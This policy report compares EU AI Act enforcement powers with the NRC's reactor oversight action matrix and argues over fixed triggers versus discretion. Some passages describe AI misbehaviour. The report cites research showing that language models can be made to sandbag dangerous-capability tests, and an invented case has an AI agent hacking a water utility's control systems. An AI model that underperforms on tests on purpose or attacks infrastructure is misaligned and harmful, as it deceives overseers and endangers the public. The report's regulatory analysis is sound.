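The AI Act's enforcement steps and the columns of the NRC's action matrix both run from routine supervision to stopping the activity. The NRC rates every operating reactor by placing it in a column, and each column comes with an expected response. The EU steps are powers that the Commission may choose not to use, so a provider with serious problems may face none of them.

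### Matching the steps to the columns

Neither regulator has published a comparison of the two systems, so the pairing below is this report's own. It matches the Commission's steps with the action matrix columns by how far each goes beyond routine supervision.

| EU step | Closest column | Similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1. Licensee Response | Covers every company, without suspicion | The NRC inspects every reactor; the AI Office has no inspection programme for models |
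| Information request | 2. Regulatory Response | First formal step beyond routine supervision | Column 2 requires a White input; a request requires no sign of a problem |
| Evaluation | 3. Degraded Performance | The regulator examines the problem for itself | Column 3 requires a Yellow input; the AI Office can evaluate a systemic-risk model without any finding |
| Required mitigation | 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | The regulator holds the company to specific improvements | One weak safeguard may justify mitigation; Column 4 requires two Yellow inputs or one Red |
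| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 5. Unacceptable Performance | Supply or operation stops, or at least shrinks | Column 5 is a judgement about the licensee; a market measure concerns one model |

Monitoring fits Column 1 fairly well, because both systems leave the company to deal with minor problems itself. But NRC inspectors work at the plant and see much more than the AI Office, which relies mostly on published documents, complaints and what providers report.

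Information requests are a poor match for Column 2. The Commission sent its August 2026 requests to more than 30 companies without finding that any had done anything wrong, and in that respect the requests resemble the data that every reactor licensee sends the NRC each quarter. The NRC's 2026 manual lists a formal "demand for information" as a possible measure in Column 4.

Which column an evaluation corresponds to depends on why the AI Office carries it out. If it routinely tested every new advanced model, the tests would resemble the baseline inspections of Column 1. An evaluation that follows a poor answer to an information request is closer to Column 3, where NRC inspectors check for themselves how far a problem extends.

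A provider's binding commitments are the best parallel to Column 4. In both cases the company proposes improvements and the regulator records them in a formal document. The NRC's document, a confirmatory action letter, has less legal force than the Commission's decision, although the NRC can follow the letter with an order.

Market measures and Column 5 can both end in a shutdown, but they rest on different powers. The NRC can suspend a reactor's licence. AI models aren't licensed, so the Commission has to request a model's withdrawal and can fine the provider for refusing. The Commission could also restrict one version of a model from a company it otherwise trusts, an option with no equivalent in Column 5.

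### Seven points of comparison

| Point | Commission | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | Broad conditions, such as "necessary and appropriate" | Coloured inputs; for Column 5, a judgement that the NRC cannot rely on the licensee |
| Expected or discretionary | Discretionary at every step | A minimum response in each column, with further measures discretionary |
| How several problems add up | No rule | Two Yellow inputs lead to Column 4; White inputs never add up to a higher column |
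| Who decides | The Commission, including the AI Office, after consulting or informing the Board | Regional offices in most cases; more senior officials as the column rises |
| What the regulator publishes | No general duty to publish individual steps | Each reactor's column, its assessment letters and most findings |
| Return to normal oversight | No general rule | After a successful supplemental inspection; Column 4 also requires the promised improvements |
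| Skipping steps | Allowed, unless a step depends on an earlier one | One Red input takes a reactor straight to Column 4; the NRC can issue an order in any column |

The Commission has more freedom than the NRC to consider small problems together. Since May 2026 the NRC has had no rule that treats several White inputs as one larger problem. In the EU, if a provider publishes its training summary late, reports an incident vaguely and sends a confusing answer to a question, each problem might matter little alone, but together they could persuade the AI Office to evaluate the model. However, a provider can't know in advance how many small problems the AI Office will tolerate.

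The NRC publishes much more than the Commission. It sends every reactor an annual assessment letter within 10 weeks of the end of the year. If a reactor has been in Column 3 or higher, the NRC normally also holds a public meeting within 16 weeks. For security problems, it discloses only that a problem above Green exists, not how many there are or their colours. This protects the plant from attackers while still letting the public know that something is wrong.

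The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the list does not cover how well their providers behave. In September 2026, according to Cornelißen, the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models involved in the agent incidents were available in the EU.

A provider may also never learn that the AI Office is satisfied, because the Commission has to tell it so only if the case ends in binding commitments or the closing of fine proceedings. The NRC sends a reactor licensee a letter saying so when its reactor returns to Column 1.

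The two systems are most alike in how they skip steps. Both regulators normally start with the milder ones, but neither has to.

### One invented case under both systems

A hypothetical provider sells a systemic-risk model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. An AI agent running on the model breaks into a Belgian water company's network and stops two pumping stations. The provider reports the incident but gives incomplete answers to the Commission's questions. The AI Office then evaluates the model and finds that its safeguards are weak.

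The reactor version begins with an unplanned shutdown. The licensee then leaves some maintenance records out of its answers to the NRC, and inspectors find that a backup pump would probably have failed in an emergency.

Article 55 obliges the provider to report the incident without undue delay. The Code gives signatories two days to report if an incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The AI Office does not have to act on the report. The Commission may request information, and the AI Office may go straight to an evaluation because this is a systemic-risk model. If the scientific panel sent a qualified alert, the AI Office would have to decide within two weeks whether to act.

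The reactor licensee must normally report an unplanned shutdown within four hours. One shutdown is too few to turn the performance indicator White, so the reactor stays in Column 1 unless inspectors find a significant deficiency behind it. So neither system escalates automatically at this point, but the NRC has inspectors at the plant who can start asking questions the same day.

Article 91 obliges the provider to supply the information requested. If the provider intentionally or negligently leaves something out, the Commission may fine it. An incomplete answer also makes it easier to justify an evaluation for compliance, because the information gathered is insufficient. The Commission may instead send more questions or take no further action.

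NRC rules also require complete and accurate information, but the missing records could lead to a fine without changing the reactor's column. If the licensee has committed several such violations within a year, the NRC must consider a follow-up inspection and should record its reasons either way. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2017), which explains the reasoning behind the matrix, adds that an accumulation of these violations may justify a deviation from it. An unhelpful answer can lead to closer scrutiny more directly under the AI Act than under the matrix.

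Suppose the evaluators get past the model's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts, and the agent then attacks the kind of control system that water companies use. If this raises a serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level, the Commission may request mitigation. It may also accept commitments, restrict the model or start proceedings for a fine. Before requesting a measure, it must normally hear the provider, and it must inform the Board. But no rule requires it to request a measure, and the Act does not specify how much safer the model must become or how quickly.

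The NRC calculates that the reactor's faulty pump raised the core damage frequency by 2 × 10^-5 a year, which makes the finding Yellow and puts the reactor in Column 3. The NRC is expected to carry out a 95002 inspection, and the head of its regional office should meet the licensee in public. The NRC could still order a shutdown under its general powers, but a shutdown is not one of the actions listed in Column 3.

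The matrix guarantees that the NRC will look more closely, but it does not guarantee a particular repair. The NRC's ordinary safety rules are what require the licensee to make repairs. The process can also be slow, since the NRC allows itself up to 255 days to settle a finding's colour. The Commission could demand much more, and sooner, but it could also decide not to act on the test results.

The NRC keeps a finding open until its inspectors are satisfied with the company's repair. The AI Office may test a company's new safeguards, but the Act does not require it to, even if the Commission requested those safeguards.

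In the real events of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic at first supplied information voluntarily, so gaps in it would not have breached Article 91.

### The case for fixed triggers

The NRC created the matrix in large part because its staff wanted the agency to draw objective conclusions from the evidence and respond to them predictably. A licensee can see how the NRC will respond to a Yellow finding and plan for it. An AI company preparing to release a model has no comparable way to judge whether the Commission will respond to a failed safety test with a few questions or a request for withdrawal.

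A fixed trigger can also help a regulator that is under pressure. If the Commission restricted an American model, the US government would probably accuse it of targeting an American company. The Commission could answer more convincingly if a published rule had prescribed the same response for the French company Mistral AI.

There is some evidence that outside pressure has little effect on which column the NRC places a reactor in. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, examined the first ten years of results in *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011). Reactors in the north-east, such as Indian Point, received far more attention from the media and Congress than those elsewhere. Yet in an average quarter, each of the NRC's four regions had five or six reactors outside Column 1, or between about 19% and 25% of its reactors. The north-eastern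 region was in the middle at 23%. These are averages, so they cannot rule out pressure in individual cases.

Automatic responses may also help when a company denies that it has a problem. UCS describes how the owner of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona dismissed early warnings as isolated events. The NRC added inspections without first having to persuade the owner, and they found more problems. After the plant's performance had fallen to Column 4, the owner replaced its senior managers, and the new ones improved it.

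The other main argument for a published trigger is equal treatment. In November 2026, the AI Office sent questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic, though other companies had also had incidents. There may have been good reasons for this, such as the severity of the Hugging Face attack. A published trigger would have required the Commission to question the other companies too or explain why it had not.

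But fixed triggers are less objective than they look if officials control the inputs. Performance indicators were Green more than 99% of the time, according to a 2006 government review that UCS cites, so a reactor's column depended almost entirely on the NRC's own findings. UCS argues that these findings involved many subjective judgements. It also reports claims by unnamed NRC insiders that managers sometimes chose a colour according to how many inspectors were free. In one case, managers allegedly changed a proposed Yellow finding to Green because Yellow would have required inspections that the region could not staff. Outsiders cannot check these accounts, but managers who are short of inspectors do have an incentive to choose a less serious colour.

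The AI Office would face a stronger version of the same incentive. If a rule required an evaluation after every serious incident and ten companies reported one in the same month, a safety unit of about 38 people would have to do ten evaluations. Its staff might start finding reasons to classify some of the incidents as not serious.

The thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary. The NRC later acknowledged that it had no documented technical basis for its original rule that two White inputs in a cornerstone equalled one Yellow. In 2014 the staff lengthened the time a cornerstone had to stay degraded before it could help move a reactor into Column 4, from more than four quarters to more than five. They did this to give regional offices more time to schedule inspections.

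### The case for discretion

AI models change much faster than reactors. The NRC can use the same core damage thresholds for decades because most American reactors are decades old and their basic design is fixed. A test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be too easy for every new model next year. The Commission would have to update its triggers constantly, and companies would lobby over each change.

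Companies could also game the indicators. If the AI Office counted incidents, the provider that looked hardest for them would appear the most dangerous. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports. If each incident occurred in a single run, a company that checked only a random tenth of the same runs would have had this chance of finding none:

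0.9^3 ≈ 73%.

The less careful company would probably have had a perfect score on an incident count. The NRC's new exemption for White findings that licensees identify themselves is partly a response to the same problem.

Tests of a model's capabilities can mislead too. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that language models can be prompted or trained to deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests. A provider might exploit this to keep a model below a threshold. Reactor operators can falsify records, but equipment such as a pump does not perform differently because it is being inspected.

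The NRC also has an accepted way to calculate risk, which AI regulators lack. Engineers agree on what core damage is, know which combinations of failures can cause it and have decades of data on how often valves and pumps fail. AI has no single equivalent of core damage. The probability that someone uses a model to build a weapon depends on how many people want to, how skilled they are and what else is available to them. Those people may also change their methods when a provider adds a safeguard.

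Even with good calculations, a rating is based only on what the regulator has found. At a public meeting in April 2002, a month after workers discovered the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid, the NRC presented its assessment for the previous year, which put the plant among the best in the country. According to an internal NRC review quoted by UCS, the agency had given the plant less attention because it thought the plant was performing well. Fewer inspections produced fewer findings, which seemed to confirm the good rating.

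UCS's own list of top performers also became outdated. It named ten reactors that had stayed in Column 1 for the whole first decade, but two of them, Pilgrim and Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, were in Column 4 by the end of 2015. A fixed system that gave AI providers with clean records much less scrutiny could likewise rely too much on past performance.

The arguments for discretion are strongest against a rule that automatically imposes a severe measure, such as withdrawing a model because of one test score. They are weaker against a rule that requires the AI Office to ask questions, because a badly chosen trigger would then only waste some time.

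### Proposals for graded oversight of AI

Researchers have proposed several indicators that could play the part of the NRC's colours.

Training compute is the easiest to measure, and the AI Act already uses it to presume systemic risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but argue that it should not determine which safeguards a model needs. Hooker is more critical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, partly because developers keep getting more out of smaller models. Both arguments are reasons not to use compute to choose between, say, an information request and a restriction.

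Other proposals base decisions on what a model can do. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on companies to make "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if a model showed specific dangerous capabilities. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest first deciding how much risk is acceptable, for example as a probability of a given number of deaths. Companies would use that figure to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds because current risk estimates are too unreliable to use directly.

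A dangerous capability matters less if the safeguards are good. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs a key risk indicator, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, which shows how dangerous a model may be, with a key control indicator, which shows how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicator must reach a set level. In the invented case, if the model had a strong hacking score, attempts to get past the safeguards would have to succeed much less often than 30 times in 100.

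*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) goes furthest towards the nuclear model. It sets out a method for tracing how a system could cause harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. Assessors have to state their assumptions, which others can then challenge. But many of the numbers would come from expert judgement, and two careful teams could differ by a factor of ten, which is the difference between White and Yellow on the NRC's scale.

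In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and colleagues recommend a compromise in which regulators start with broad principles, closely supervise how companies apply them, and move towards specific rules as they learn more. The EU has done something close to this, but the approach depends on a regulator with enough expertise to supervise closely, and the AI Office is still building that expertise.

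The Code of Practice already contains part of a graded system. Signatories must define measurable tiers of systemic risk, based on a model's capabilities, and explain what they will do when a model reaches each tier. Unlike the matrix, the Code lets each company set its own tiers and responses, so the same test result could put one company's model in a high tier and a competitor's in a low one. The AI Office could compare the companies' tiers and publish a common minimum, which would be much easier than creating a new scale.

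### What could the Commission adopt without numerical risk estimates?

Much of the action matrix does not depend on core damage calculations. The NRC uses set criteria for security and emergency preparedness, and Column 5 rests on judgement. The Commission could likewise attach a minimum response to events that are fairly easy to recognise. The following is an illustration, not an official proposal:

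| Event | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| A provider reports a serious incident | Written questions within 10 working days |
| An answer is incomplete | A second request, or a decision on whether to evaluate the model |
| An evaluation finds weak safeguards | A request for mitigation, binding commitments, or written reasons for doing neither |
| A provider misses a deadline for mitigation | A decision on whether to open fine proceedings or restrict the model |

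The table leaves every severe measure to the Commission's judgement, but it prevents a problem from disappearing without a decision.

The requirement to give reasons may be the most useful feature to copy. When a reactor is in Column 4, the NRC must record in its annual letter its decision on whether stronger action is needed, even if it decides that none is. The AI Office could do the same after closing a qualified alert or finding a weakness that it decides not to pursue. It could withhold technical details, much as the NRC does with security findings.

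The Commission could also tell each provider what would end the extra scrutiny. According to the NRC's manual, the actions in a confirmatory action letter should be "as clear and objective as possible", and the reactor stays in Column 4 until inspectors have checked them. Under an equivalent rule for AI, an incident would stay open until the AI Office had verified the fix, even if the provider had since replaced the model with a new version. Otherwise a provider that releases a new model every few months could always say the problem was in the old one.

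The Commission would not need new legislation for any of this. The action matrix is guidance for NRC staff, and the Commission can likewise publish guidelines on how it intends to use its powers. The guidelines could not remove conditions in the Act, such as the need for an evaluation before the Commission requests mitigation, but they would carry some weight in court. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes such rules, and may not depart from them in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. This requirement would work much like the NRC's procedure for deviating from the matrix.

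Guidelines of this kind would reduce the Commission's flexibility somewhat and take a good deal of staff time. With its current staff, the AI Office could probably commit to sending questions after every serious incident, but not to running a thorough test each time.
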